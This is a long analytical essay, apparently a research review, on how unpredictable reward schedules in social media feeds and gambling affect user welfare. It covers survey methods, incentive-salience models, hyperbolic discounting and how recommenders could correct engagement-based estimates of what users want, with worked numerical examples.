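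More seriously, the 31 percent doesn't measure the schedule effect. People have self-control problems with many things that reward them predictably. In the survey by Allcott and colleagues, unhealthy food was among the things people most often said they consumed in the wrong amount, and a packet of crisps tastes the same every time. A feed that delivered its posts at noon and six might still tempt the woman to stay longer than she planned. Bao's results suggest another cause, the length of each episode. In his model, viewers keep giving in to the next minute, and lengthening episodes from one minute to seven would reduce the harm from temptation by 18 percent without changing how predictable the story is.

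The estimates can also miss a real schedule effect. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats any bias they didn't measure as a preference. If unpredictable wins increase someone's betting, and she neither misjudges her returns nor wants to bet less, the model counts the increase as enjoyment. The same happens if the pull of uncertain reward affects her plans as well as her actions. A woman who sets tomorrow's limit with the phone in her hand may already feel some of the "wanting" that the limit is supposed to control.

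Treating advance choices as the standard is itself a judgement, as Bernheim and Rangel's objections to the evening choices showed. Brown and colleagues make this judgement openly, partly because psychiatric research suggests that problem gamblers can't weigh consequences properly when they feel the urge to bet. That research is a good reason to trust a problem gambler's plans over her impulses, but a weaker reason to do the same for someone who planned to watch four videos and watched six.

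Even as measures of mistakes and self-control, the figures don't transfer well from one activity to another. Lottery players underestimate what the game pays back, while sports bettors overestimate their returns, perhaps because picking a winning team seems to depend on skill. People doing the same activity also differ widely. About 9 percent of the bettors were too pessimistic about their returns, and another 10 percent overestimated them by more than 20 cents per dollar.

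The average person's bias can be the wrong size for a correction, even when everyone gets the same one. The two biases that Brown and colleagues measured total more than 8 cents per dollar for the average bettor. But they calculate that the best uniform tax to offset them would be about 5 cents per dollar, because the people who bet the most are less overoptimistic. A learner that applied the average bettor's error to every dollar would correct the heaviest bettors too much.

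### The missing experiment

Allcott and colleagues call for research that separates features people would reject if they chose in advance from features that are simply entertaining. For variable reward, this requires an experiment that changes only the reward schedule. It could use an app that shows short clips, most of them dull. For one group, every fifth tap would bring a clip of a kind participants had said they liked. For the other, each tap would have a one-in-five chance of bringing one. Both groups would get the same average reward per tap.

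A third group could have the same irregular pattern as the second, but with an on-screen counter showing how many taps remained until the next good clip. The rewards would still be unevenly spaced, but they would be predictable. If this group tapped as little as the group on the fixed schedule, then unpredictability, not uneven spacing, would be responsible for the second group's extra tapping.

Participants should be new to the app, since the effect of early uncertainty might linger in people as it did in rats. Switching half of each group later would show how long the effect lasts. The experimenters should also tell everyone the odds and then ask them to estimate their chance of a good clip. People who overestimate it, as the sports bettors did, might tap more for that reason alone.

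The evening before, each person would choose how many taps to have the next day. The app would enforce that number on a few randomly chosen days, to give people a reason to choose carefully. On the other days, they could tap as much as they liked. Choosing for a single day should involve less of the uncertainty that discouraged bettors from setting limits.

Suppose that people on the fixed schedule choose 28 taps a day in advance and make 30, while people on the variable schedule choose 32 and make 40. The variable schedule adds ten taps a day. People on it exceed their advance choice by eight taps, compared with two on the fixed schedule, so six of the ten added taps are ones they would not have chosen in advance. Those six are 15 percent of their tapping, the kind of figure that the existing studies can't provide. People wanted the other four beforehand, perhaps because they like the suspense.

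Ratings of enjoyment would show whether they do. The experimenters could ask for ratings at random moments, after empty taps as well as good ones, because rating only the good clips would leave out most of the experience. In some sessions everyone should make the same number of taps. Otherwise the variable group might enjoy each clip less because they had seen more of them, which would make the schedule look worse than it is.

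If people on the variable schedule tapped more but didn't enjoy it more, and had planned to tap less, their plans and their experience would both support a discount. If they enjoyed each tap more and had chosen the extra taps the night before, the right discount would be zero, no matter how much more they tapped.

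## What can reports of experience add?

The experiment proposed above would ask people, at random moments while they tap, how they feel. No one has run it, but researchers and platforms already ask people about their feeds in other ways. The answers often conflict with people's behaviour. They also conflict with one another, because the questions measure different kinds of utility.

### Ways to ask

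The most direct method is experience sampling, in which people report how they feel when prompted by phone at random moments. Their answers measure experienced utility. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker et al., 2026) cites a study of this kind that linked Twitter use to a short-term drop in well-being. The link was a correlation, so people may open Twitter when their mood is already falling.

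Platforms usually ask about a single item while the user still remembers it clearly. The Chinese short-video company Kuaishou shows some viewers the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" at the bottom of the screen. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) justifies this design with the theory of experienced utility. That is reasonable, since viewers need to recall only a few seconds, although the word "satisfied" can also prompt them to judge the video's quality.

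Researchers can measure remembered utility by asking people at bedtime whether the evening's scrolling was worth the time. They can also ask for stated preferences over content, such as whether someone wants to see more posts like this one. The answer depends partly on predicted utility and partly on wishes that have little to do with mood. The woman might laugh at a video about a celebrity's divorce and still say she wants fewer videos like it.

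### One session, several ratings

Suppose she scrolls through 50 posts. On a scale from 0 to 10, she would give 46 of them a 2 and the other four, including the last post, an 8. The mean rating is (46 × 2 + 4 × 8)/50 = 2.48.

Her memory of the session may be much better than that. Kahneman and colleagues report that people's later judgements of an experience roughly follow the average of its most intense moment and its final one, and depend little on its length. By this peak-end rule, she would remember the session as an 8. If the same posts had ended with a dull one, she would remember the session as a 5.

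She would also remember a ten-post session as an 8 if it had the same four good posts, one of them last, although its mean rating is 4.4. Suppose she would have rated the same time away from her phone at 3 throughout. If we add up the differences post by post, the short session leaves her 14 points better off than time away from her phone, and the long one leaves her 26 points worse off. But if she judged both sessions by memory, she would have no reason to prefer the short one.

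The mean of 2.48 treats every post as equally long. If all the posts are 30-second videos and she leaves the dull ones after three seconds, she spends 138 seconds on dull videos and 120 on good ones, and her rating averaged over time is 4.79. Kuaishou's question would give another result because it appears only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point, so she would never see it during a dull video.

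| When she gives her rating | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| After every post | Experienced utility per post | 2.48 |
| At random seconds during the session | Experienced utility over time | 4.79 |
| Only after watching for seven seconds | Experience of the posts that held her attention | 8 |
| After the session, with a good post last | Remembered utility | 8 |
| After the session, with a dull post last | Remembered utility | 5 |

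If every post had been equally good, all five results would be the same. They differ under variable reward because most moments are dull and a few are very good, so each result depends on which moments the question covers.

### A sampling plan

To measure how the feed affects her, an analyst should prompt her at random times, regardless of what she has just done, to rate how she feels. Some prompts will arrive while she waits for a refresh, some during dull posts and some during good ones. Others should arrive just after she closes the app, in case she feels worse then, and at times when she hasn't touched the phone. The analyst needs those last ratings as a comparison to tell whether checking makes a difference.

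For a slot-machine player, the prompts should cover the seconds when the reels are spinning as well as the moments after losses and wins. If a machine pays on 9 percent of plays, ten prompts after randomly chosen plays have a 39 percent chance of missing every win. A casino knows which plays won, so it can ask about wins more often and then give those answers less weight. If the woman rated ten good posts and ten dull ones, the plain average would be 5, but weighting the two groups by how often they occur would bring it back to 2.48.

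This is harder to do in a feed, where the posts a user will like aren't known in advance. Researchers can instead ask about posts chosen at random, including those the user skips, as Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta did in *Retentive Relevance*, a comparison of survey questions. Even a well-timed prompt interrupts the experience it measures, which is a particular problem with gamblers who play to stay absorbed.

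### When people rate what the algorithm picked

Much of the research on reports and engagement compares the content people engage with to the content they say they want. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited the feeds of 806 Twitter users (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). For each user, they collected the first ten tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm, which ranked tweets by predicted engagement, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users saw the tweets in random order and said of each one whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

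Readers rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. The audit therefore shows that engagement and stated preference clearly conflict on political tweets and agree only weakly elsewhere. The algorithm's tweets also left readers both angrier and happier, and we couldn't see both effects in a single rating.

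Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets that each user most wanted to see. It contained less anger and less partisan content, mainly because it dropped tweets from the user's political opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the opponents stayed about as common. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, so a platform with millions might do better, but people's stated preferences also have biases.

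The audit can't detect the effect of a reward schedule, because users answered questions about every tweet in turn and never had to scroll past dull ones in the hope of a good one. Two feeds containing the same tweets in a different order would get the same average score, even if one kept people scrolling twice as long.

In other studies, people design a feed. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) reports a study of 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but engaged with unreliable sources. Participants arranged a news feed for an imaginary person, which made it less tempting to present themselves well. They found the feeds they arranged more satisfying and of higher quality than one that maximised engagement. The study excluded people without a gap between what they said they wanted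 and what they engaged with, so it can't show how common that gap is. Choosing for someone else may also encourage people to pick what they think others ought to read.

How researchers ask people what they want affects whether people like the result. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants preferred a feed built from an interview about their wishes 48 percent of the time and the baseline feed 29 percent of the time. In another group, which used a structured manual method instead of an interview, the figures were 33 and 28 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

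These studies are short, but Stray and colleagues changed the ranking of posts on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election, using a browser extension and 9,386 desktop users. They tested five alternatives meant to reduce hostility or add reliable news. Taken together, the alternatives lowered active use of Facebook and Reddit but raised it on X by 0.32 minutes a day. Reports of positive experiences fell slightly, and well-being did not change. If a learner inferred greater enjoyment from the extra time on X, the survey results would not support that inference, though all of these changes are small.

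### Paying people to leave

Revealed preference implies that someone who will give up Facebook only for money must be getting something from it. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of how people feel without it. Before the 2020 US election, the researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all willing to deactivate their accounts for $25 a week. They offered a random 27 percent $150 to stay away for six weeks, and paid the rest $25 to stay away for only the first week.

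Afterwards, participants reported how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. Leaving Facebook improved an index of the three answers by 0.060 standard deviations, enough to move a typical user from the 50th to about the 52nd percentile. Leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041 standard deviations, but this effect was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes. Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve well-being by about 0.27 standard deviations on average.

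These people asked for payment to leave Facebook and then felt slightly better for having left. That counts against treating the price as a measure of mood, but it doesn't prove they were wrong to ask for it. They may have valued Facebook for news or contact with relatives, even if it didn't make them happier.

The results are also weak evidence about variable reward. People who left Facebook spent about three-quarters of the freed time on other apps, and people who left Instagram spent all of it on other apps. Many of those apps have unpredictable feeds too. If unpredictability caused most of the harm, people who swapped one such feed for another might feel hardly any different.

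More recent evidence is weaker. Michigan Public's *A short social media detox improves mental health, a study shows* (2025) covers a study in which young adults reported fewer mental health symptoms after a week of using social media less. It also mentions a meta-analysis that links limits on social media to higher well-being. But the one-week study was not a randomised trial, as The Star's *Study finds mental health benefit to one-week social media break* (2025) notes. Participants also spent slightly more time on their phones that week than before. People who sign up for a detox probably expect to feel better, and without a comparison group the study cannot separate the effect of that expectation from the effect of the break.

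### Learning from ratings and choices together

A recommender can use both choices and ratings as evidence. In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025) give each item two values for each user: enrichment, which is what the user gets from it, and temptation, which is its immediate pull. Their model assumes that both values affect choices and ratings, but that enrichment has more weight in ratings than in choices.

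Suppose that choices give enrichment a weight of 0.25 and temptation 0.75, and that ratings reverse these weights. If a video scores 6 in the woman's choices and 4 in her ratings, then

0.25 × enrichment + 0.75 × temptation = 6

0.75 × enrichment + 0.25 × temptation = 4

The solution is an enrichment of 3 and a temptation of 7. Her rating was too high because it included some of the temptation. If ratings reflected only enrichment, enrichment would be 4. The result depends on how far the analyst trusts her ratings, and their accuracy is hard to observe.

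Ranking by enrichment alone can fail. One of the three researchers rented a DVD of the nearly four-hour film *Lawrence of Arabia* and returned it unwatched after four months, but finally saw the film on a 15-hour flight, when there was little else to do. The proposed recommender therefore accounts for what people would otherwise do. It might offer an entertaining science programme to someone about to gamble, but something less tempting to a student who should be revising.

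In simulations with 1,000 users, this method produced more enrichment than ranking by clicks or by ratings. It also did better in a test with real film ratings, although the researchers had to simulate the clicks and assumed that temptation did not affect the ratings. They say the model suits services like Netflix better than feeds, where people consume an item almost as soon as it appears. The model also treats temptation as a property of each item, whereas a schedule effect comes from the order in which good and bad items arrive.

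Ranking items only by engagement can reduce welfare even when people always choose what is best for them. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a platform that shows two items at a time. Everyone likes popular items moderately, while niche items are worth a great deal to a few people and slightly bad for everyone else. A click counts the same whether an item is worth 1 or 99 to the person who clicks. If few enough people love niche items, a platform that maximises clicks will never show those items, so it will never learn who those people are.

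An alternative policy shows one item of each kind at first, then drops the niche items for users who don't choose them. When the platform gives reasonable weight to the future, this policy raises users' total utility by 51 to 54 percent and lowers engagement by at most 1.2 percent. If the platform gives the future no weight, utility rises by 29 percent and engagement falls by 10.6 percent.

These results come from a model, and the policy achieves them without asking people any questions. They show that counting clicks can lead a platform to serve people badly even if no one's choices are distorted. Exploring by showing people more items that they will probably dislike but might love also makes their rewards less predictable, an effect the model leaves out.

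### What platforms do with the answers

Companies now say openly that engagement is not enough. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes asking randomly chosen viewers how well a video matched their interests. By the viewers' own account, 48.3 percent of the videos that Meta's earlier rules identified as matching their interests did so. A model trained on survey answers raised this to 63.2 percent. In a test on more than ten million users, high ratings rose by 5.4 percent and total engagement by 5.2 percent.

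But the survey model's score is only one input to the ranking, and Meta presents higher engagement and retention as signs of its success. If ratings and engagement rise together, the company doesn't have to choose between them. The test doesn't show what Meta would do if variable reward raised engagement and lowered ratings.

Surveys can still favour engagement, depending on which question researchers choose. Bakhshi and colleagues compared the interest question with two others, which asked viewers whether a video was worth their time and how likely they were to return to the platform for similar posts. Each question received about 59,000 to 76,000 answers across 18 countries. Answers about returning had a correlation of 0.63 with those about time well spent and 0.58 with those about interest, so the questions overlap but are not interchangeable. The researchers favour the question about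 returning because it best predicts whether people come back the next day.

Judging a survey question by how well it predicts whether people return is sensible for a business, but it selects the wrong question for measuring welfare if people return partly because of the reward schedule. Asked how likely she is to return, a woman who knows she will be back tomorrow whether or not she enjoys it should answer "very likely". Her answer accurately predicts her behaviour, so it is distorted as a measure of her welfare in the same way as her behaviour.

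Li and colleagues check their question in a similar way, showing that satisfied viewers engage with a video more than they usually do, and dissatisfied viewers less. This is good evidence that people don't answer at random. But the more closely reports have to agree with engagement to count as valid, the less they can correct the errors in using engagement to measure welfare.

### Why reports can mislead

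Very few people answer survey questions. Kuaishou shows its question on about 0.5 percent of views, and fewer than 2 percent of those questions get a response, so it gets less than one answer per 10,000 views. Its engineers gave the answers a separate part of the model so that data on behaviour would not swamp them. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025), an account of building a news recommender for research, reports very low engagement with weekly surveys. In the ranking experiment by Stray and colleagues, survey responses fell from 16,823 at the start to 3,739 at the end. Fewer than 1 percent of the people invited to the Facebook and Instagram study completed it.

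Low response rates distort the average most when the chance of answering depends on the experience itself. Suppose the woman answers 20 percent of prompts after good posts but only 5 percent after dull ones. The average of her answers would be 3.55 instead of 2.48. Bakhshi and colleagues weight answers to correct for differences in age, region and past activity between people who respond and people who don't. That would not help here, because the same person is more likely to answer after a good post than after a dull one.

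People also adapt. After a year on a dull feed, she might rate an ordinary post a 4 because she has forgotten what a good evening feels like, or because she has come to enjoy the post more. Her rating alone can't distinguish between these explanations. She may also give the answer she thinks she should, especially if she keeps reading in newspapers that scrolling is bad for her. Allcott and colleagues paid their comparison group to leave for a week partly so that everyone would feel part of the same study, but they acknowledge that the problem may remain.

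Even a sincere answer depends on how the question is worded. Bernheim and colleagues imagine a man named Norman whose well-being depends only on hunger and fatigue. He is at 3 for hunger and 6 for fatigue, on a scale where higher is better. Asked how happy he is, he says 4, which gives hunger twice the weight of fatigue. Asked how satisfied he is, he says 5, which reverses the weights. Neither answer is wrong, because "happy" and "satisfied" suggest different ways of combining his feelings, but the words don't show which combination reflects what he cares about.

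Bernheim and colleagues tested whether happiness and overall satisfaction capture everything that matters to people when they choose. Participants made decisions about sharing money, such as whether to take $2 and give a partner 50 cents or take $4 and give the partner nothing. They rated how much happiness and overall satisfaction each option would bring them, and also how much guilt, pride, fairness, unfairness and financial satisfaction. If the first two ratings captured everything that mattered, the other five would not have helped to predict choices, but they did, even after the researchers allowed for measurement error. An early draft of the paper gives the number of participants as 2,740.

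The researchers conclude that happiness and satisfaction are not "sufficient statistics" for welfare, meaning that those two ratings alone don't fully capture how well off someone is by her own standards. The experiment was about generosity, where guilt and pride matter, so the two ratings might miss less when someone is using a feed. The researchers also assume that people want things only for how those things make them feel, which many philosophers reject.

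Their remedy is to ask about several feelings separately and use people's choices to estimate how much each one matters. Variable reward makes this risky. If the woman checks her phone forty times a day because of "wanting", and the survey includes a question about suspense, an analyst may wrongly conclude that she cares enormously about suspense. The analyst could reduce this risk by estimating the weights from choices she makes in advance, away from the phone, and applying them to the feelings she reports while checking.

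### When reports and behaviour conflict

The woman's choices reflect e + s, the experienced value of a check plus the schedule effect. Her reports reflect e + m, where m is the error from wording, mood or a wish to give the right answer. Even if the analyst could put both on the same scale, the difference between them would be s − m. If she checks forty times but gives a low rating, the schedule may have a strong pull, or she may be embarrassed to say she likes the feed.

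Comparing her ratings under two schedules largely avoids this difficulty. If she uses the same wording and is equally embarrassed under both, m cancels out, and the change in her ratings measures the change in e. We can then use reports to test whether she makes the extra checks because she enjoys the suspense, which we couldn't do from choices alone. If she checks more often but her ratings don't change, a preference for suspense is a poor explanation for the extra checks.

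If ratings vary as much as they did in the 50-post session, a manageable 200 under each schedule would be enough to detect a half-point change in the average. The standard error of the difference between the two averages would be about 0.16 points. The analyst would still have to check whether the schedule had changed how she uses the scale, for example by asking her to rate the same few videos under both schedules.

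Reports can't settle every conflict. If she rates most checks 2 but says she wants to keep checking because a friend is ill, both answers may be accurate, and neither shows which should count for more.

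## Can a learner model the effect of the schedule itself?

A platform has few ratings but a very large log of behaviour, and an analyst who knew how unpredictable reward affects choice could make far better use of that log. The analyst would model how the reward schedule pushes the woman to check, fit this model to her behaviour, and infer her welfare from whatever the schedule doesn't explain. Subtracting a single number from every estimate is a crude version of this. A full model would give different corrections for different people and situations. It would also predict how she would respond to a new schedule, so an experiment could test it.

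### A factor for "wanting"

Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, turn the theory of "wanting" into a formula. A rat that hears a tone before each squirt of sugar solution learns a value for the tone. In standard models of learning, this value changes only when the rat has new experience of the sugar. Zhang and colleagues add a factor, κ (kappa), for the current state of the rat's body:

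pull of a cue = κ · r + γ · V

r is the reward that the cue immediately predicts, V is the learned value of whatever comes after it, and γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. When the rat is in the same state as during learning, κ is 1 and the pull equals the learned value. Hunger or amphetamine can raise κ above 1, and a full stomach can lower it below 1.

An experiment with salt shows why learning alone isn't enough. Rats learned that a tone came before a solution three times as salty as seawater, which they found unpleasant. The experimenters then gave the rats injections that made them short of sodium and played the tone without any salt. Neurons in the ventral pallidum, a region that carries signals about reward, now fired at least as strongly to this tone as to one that had predicted sugar. The rats had never been short of sodium before and had not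 tasted salt since the injections, so they couldn't have learned that it had become worth having. Multiplying a negative value by κ can't make it positive, so for cases like this Zhang and colleagues add the logarithm of κ to the reward instead.

In both versions κ depends on the body, not on how often a reward follows the cue. An analyst who lets κ rise with uncertainty is therefore extending the model beyond what Zhang and colleagues proposed or tested. Rats respond more to a lever that is followed by a reward half the time than to one that always is, and Heck and colleagues argue that incentive salience theory doesn't explain this by itself. The reason to try the extension is that a larger κ is a simple way to describe the effect.

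Suppose a reward is worth 2 and arrives half the time, so it is worth 1 on average. If uncertainty raises κ to 1.8, the cue for that reward has a pull of 1.8. This is stronger than the pull of 1.5 from a cue with a κ of 1 for a reward of 1.5 that arrives every time. Someone who followed the stronger pull for a hundred choices would get about 100 units of reward instead of 150. A learner that assumed the choices reflected the rewards' value would rank the uncertain option first, but a learner given κ could divide the pull of 1.8 by κ, recover the average value of 1, and rank the certain option first.

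To use this for more than one schedule, the analyst needs a rule that connects κ to the probability of reward, p. One candidate borrows the measure of uncertainty that Linnet used for gamblers:

κ = 1 + c · p(1 − p)

With c = 3.2, κ is 1.8 when half of attempts succeed and about 1.3 when one in ten succeeds. The analyst could estimate c by offering people rewards at several probabilities and measuring how far their choices depart from what the average reward would predict. The estimate would measure how much uncertainty adds to the pull of a reward, but not how much of that added pull the person enjoys.

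A model of a feed may also need more than one κ. Zhang and colleagues give each appetite its own κ, so that a lack of salt makes salt cues more attractive but not sugar cues. If funny videos and messages from friends satisfy different appetites, the same uncertainty could affect the woman's pursuit of each differently.

### Three models of the same forty checks

*Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2004) instead attributes the distortion to environmental cues. It starts from three premises: addicts' drug use is often a mistake, experience makes people more sensitive to the cues that trigger such mistakes, and addicts understand this sensitivity and try to manage it. A cue can put a person into a "hot" mode, in which she takes the drug whatever her preferences are. The rest of the time she is in a "cold" mode and chooses sensibly, for example by avoiding places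 where she used to take it.

Under this model, a learner should ignore the choices in the log that she made in the hot mode, because they contain no information about her preferences, and use her cold-mode choices without correction. Applying the model to phones is an assumption. If it holds, variable reward might make the red badge on an app more likely to trigger the hot mode, and turning off notifications would be good evidence that she wanted fewer checks.

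The models can fit the same data and still disagree about welfare. Suppose that a woman checks at 30 of her 50 free moments when rewards come regularly and at 40 when they come unpredictably. Under the noisy-choice rule with β = 1, the value of a check relative to leaving the phone alone appears to rise from 0.41 to 1.39. At least three models account for this perfectly:

- The schedule adds 0.98 to the pull of a check, as in the logarithmic version of κ.
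- The schedule multiplies the pull by about 3.4.
- The schedule puts her in the hot mode at half of the 50 moments. She checks at all 25 of these, and at 60 percent of the others, as she did before.

All three models give the same corrected value for this woman, because the analyst fitted them to her behaviour under the regular schedule. But suppose the analyst applies the models to two other women who have only used the unpredictable feed. One checks at 30 moments and the other at 45.

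| Model of the schedule | Value of a check, 30 of 50 | Value of a check, 40 of 50 | Value of a check, 45 of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 0.41 | 1.39 | 2.20 |
| Adds 0.98 | −0.58 | 0.41 | 1.22 |
| Multiplies by 3.4 | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| Hot mode half the time | −1.39 | 0.41 | 1.39 |

For the woman who checks at 30 moments, the models lead to different conclusions even about whether checking is good for her. The multiplying model cannot change a positive value into a negative one, so it implies that anyone who checks more than half the time is better off for it. In the hot-mode model, she checks automatically at 25 moments and chooses to check at only five of the other 25, which suggests that she would rather leave the phone alone.

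An experiment could help choose between these models. If the platform made the posts so bad that each check was worth 3 less to the first woman, she would stop checking almost entirely under the multiplying model and check about eight times under the adding model. Under the hot-mode model she would still check about 27 times, because 25 of her checks don't depend on what the feed contains. The most useful data would therefore come from feeds that hardly anyone would want to use, and a platform has little reason to offer those.

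Choices may not be enough even then. *A Foundation for Cue-Triggered Behavior* develops a more general model in which cues cause sudden reversals of preference, including reversals in how people treat risk, delay and other people. The paper gives conditions that fully characterise the model, using other kinds of data as well as choices. For the woman, these data might include where she was looking or whether the badge was visible just before she picked up the phone.

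### Is "wanting" only impatience?

The formula for κ multiplies the immediate reward and leaves later ones unchanged. Zhang and colleagues note that economists use a formula of the same form, called quasi-hyperbolic discounting, for people who give extra weight to the present. This makes "wanting" difficult to measure from behaviour. If an analyst finds that the woman overweights the next post, the log would be consistent with either a high κ or impatience.

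Ainslie (2017) argues that incentive salience is a very short-lived form of reward. If a "wanted" option can win against a "liked" one, he reasons, the two must compete in a common currency, which is reward. As evidence, he notes that animals and people who stimulate dopamine areas of their own brains work hard to continue, but often fail to start again after a pause. The attraction seems to fade quickly once the stimulation is no longer close.

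The mathematics comes from hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward of size A after a delay D has a present value of

A / (1 + kD)

where k measures impatience. Suppose that k is 1 per hour. A check is worth 1 to the woman immediately, and leaving the phone alone lets her finish an article, which will be worth 1.8 in an hour's time. At the moment of choice the check is worth 1 and the article 0.9, so she checks. Five hours earlier, the check would have been worth 0.17 and the article 0.26, so she would have planned to read.

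Ainslie proposes the preferences people have from a distance as a practical standard of rationality. People can approximate that standard by deciding about a whole series of choices at once. If the woman faces the same choice three times, five hours apart, and decides all three together, the checks are worth 1.26 in total and the articles 1.31. She then leaves the phone alone, even though the first check is as close as before. Ainslie explains willpower and personal rules, such as never looking at a phone before lunch, in this way.

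Under this account, there is a schedule effect to subtract only if the schedule changes how quickly the reward comes or how much there is. It may well change the amount. Ainslie thinks that many human pleasures are limited by appetite, not supply, and that surprise and risk are among the best ways to build appetite. A person who bets her interest on an unpredictable outcome, such as a football match, may get more from it than from daydreaming about a win. Variable reward could make the feed more rewarding in the same way.

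But Ainslie also describes how people waste appetite by satisfying it too early, as when someone who is bored keeps looking at a watch. In a simple illustration where appetite grows steadily until the person consumes the reward, three well-spaced occasions give a total of 6.3 units of reward, two occasions after longer waits give 9.45, and 17 after very short waits give only 0.8. These numbers come from assumptions about how appetite grows, not from measurements. They do suggest a different diagnosis of the forty checks, which is that her appetite never builds because she can refresh the feed whenever she likes. If so, how easily she can look for messages is a bigger concern than how unpredictable they are.

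The accounts also differ on plans. Suppose the woman decides the evening before to check the unpredictable feed more often than the regular one. By Ainslie's standard, the extra checks count in full because she chose them in advance. An analyst who believes in "wanting" might still suspect that it influenced the plan.

A weakness in Ainslie's argument is that he defines reward as whatever makes the behaviour before it more likely to recur. By that definition, everything people pursue must be rewarding, including the cocaine button whose dose was too low for the users to feel. "Reward" in this sense is close to decision utility over a very short period, and it doesn't follow that each press brings a moment of pleasure. Ainslie gives a good reason to expect that "wanting" depends on delay, but he doesn't show that what people want for a moment is also briefly good for them.

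### Why engagement can rise until the user quits

None of these models describes a whole session on a platform. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model one by dividing the user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts to the post on the screen. System 2 is reflective, looks ahead, and decides whether to open the app. Kleinberg and colleagues measure welfare by system 2's preferences, which they assume, rather than show, to be the user's real ones.

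The model has four parameters. The average value of a post to system 2 is v, as long as it still wants to read. After each post, system 2 wants another with probability q. Otherwise it has had enough and gets nothing from further posts. W is the value of what else the user could have done in the time a post takes. The probability that a post appeals to system 1 is p, and when one does, the user moves on to the next post without considering whether to leave.

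A session then has two parts. In the first, system 2 wants to be there. This lasts for 1/(1 − q) posts on average, and each is worth v − W to the user after subtracting what she gives up. In the second part system 2 has had enough, but system 1 may keep her scrolling. This lasts for p/(1 − p) posts on average, and each one costs her W. Adding the parts gives

net value of a session = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

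length of a session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

System 2 knows that system 1 will take over at times, and opens the app only if the net value isn't negative.

Suppose v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9. The woman wants to read ten posts on average, for a net gain of 5. The platform now tries content with higher and higher p, keeping everything else the same.

| p | Posts she wants | Extra posts | Session length | Net value to her |
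|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 10 | 3 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.85 | none | none | 0 (she doesn't open the app) | 0 |

Each change that makes sessions longer also makes her worse off, but the platform observes only the longer sessions. Engagement peaks exactly where the net value falls to zero. If p rises any further, she stops opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this happens whenever p is the only thing that changes, and suggest that this is why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

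Posts that appeal to system 1 may also be better posts, so a high p is not always bad. Suppose v = 1.5 + 0.4p. As p rises from 0 to 0.5, sessions lengthen from 10 to 11 posts and the net value rises from 5 to 6. Beyond that point, the extra scrolling takes away more value than the better posts add. Sessions keep lengthening, and when p is about 0.9 she reads between 18 and 19 posts and gains nothing. Engagement is therefore a good guide to welfare only until p reaches about 0.5.

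This model relies heavily on the user correctly estimating how much she will gain from a session, though she doesn't need to know each parameter. If p were really 0.9 in the first example, she would lose 4 each time she opened the app. But if she thought p was 0.75, she would expect to gain 2 and would keep opening it. Some sports bettors remember their losses and still expect to break even, which suggests that people can keep making this kind of mistake for a long time.

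### Where would a schedule enter?

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that every post is an independent draw from the same distribution, and only the average value v affects the user's decisions. The model has no reward schedule, so a feed in which every post is worth 1.5 would be identical to a feed in which one post in ten is worth 15 and the rest nothing, if p and q were the same. The model also keeps the content fixed over time, and Kleinberg and colleagues suggest relaxing both assumptions in future work.

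The simplest way to add a schedule is to let p depend on it. Suppose p is 0.5 when the woman's posts arrive in a regular pattern, and an unpredictable pattern raises it to 0.8 without changing the posts. Her sessions lengthen from 11 posts to 14, and her net gain falls from 4 to 1. A learner that assumed system 2 was always in control would count every post as wanted, at 0.5 each, and infer that her gain had risen from 5.5 to 7.

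She may enjoy the suspense, in which case v should rise too. With p at 0.8, v would have to rise from 1.5 to 1.8 to restore her gain to 4, so the unpredictable feed leaves her better off only if suspense adds more than 0.3 to the average value of each post she wants to read. It is more useful to debate whether suspense adds enough value than whether people enjoy it at all, because a little enjoyment might not make up for the extra scrolling.

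Changing p alone doesn't capture how the possibility of a reward can keep someone going after a dull post. In the model, system 1 carries on because the last post appealed to it, and a dull post gives system 2 a chance to leave. But someone at a slot machine often plays again after a loss, because the next play might win. A better model would let the chance of continuing impulsively depend on the recent run of posts, such as the number of dull ones since the last good one. An analyst could then compare how people behave after the same run of posts when they know what is coming next and when they don't.

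Under this model, a platform could estimate p in several ways. It could ask people how long they wanted to stay. If the woman says that she wanted to read ten posts and the log shows that she read 13, then p/(1 − p) is 3 and p is 0.75. It could insert a break, which gives system 2 a chance to take over. If many people leave as soon as the break appears, they were probably no longer reading by choice. It could count visitors as well as minutes, because longer sessions combined with fewer people opening the app are a warning sign.

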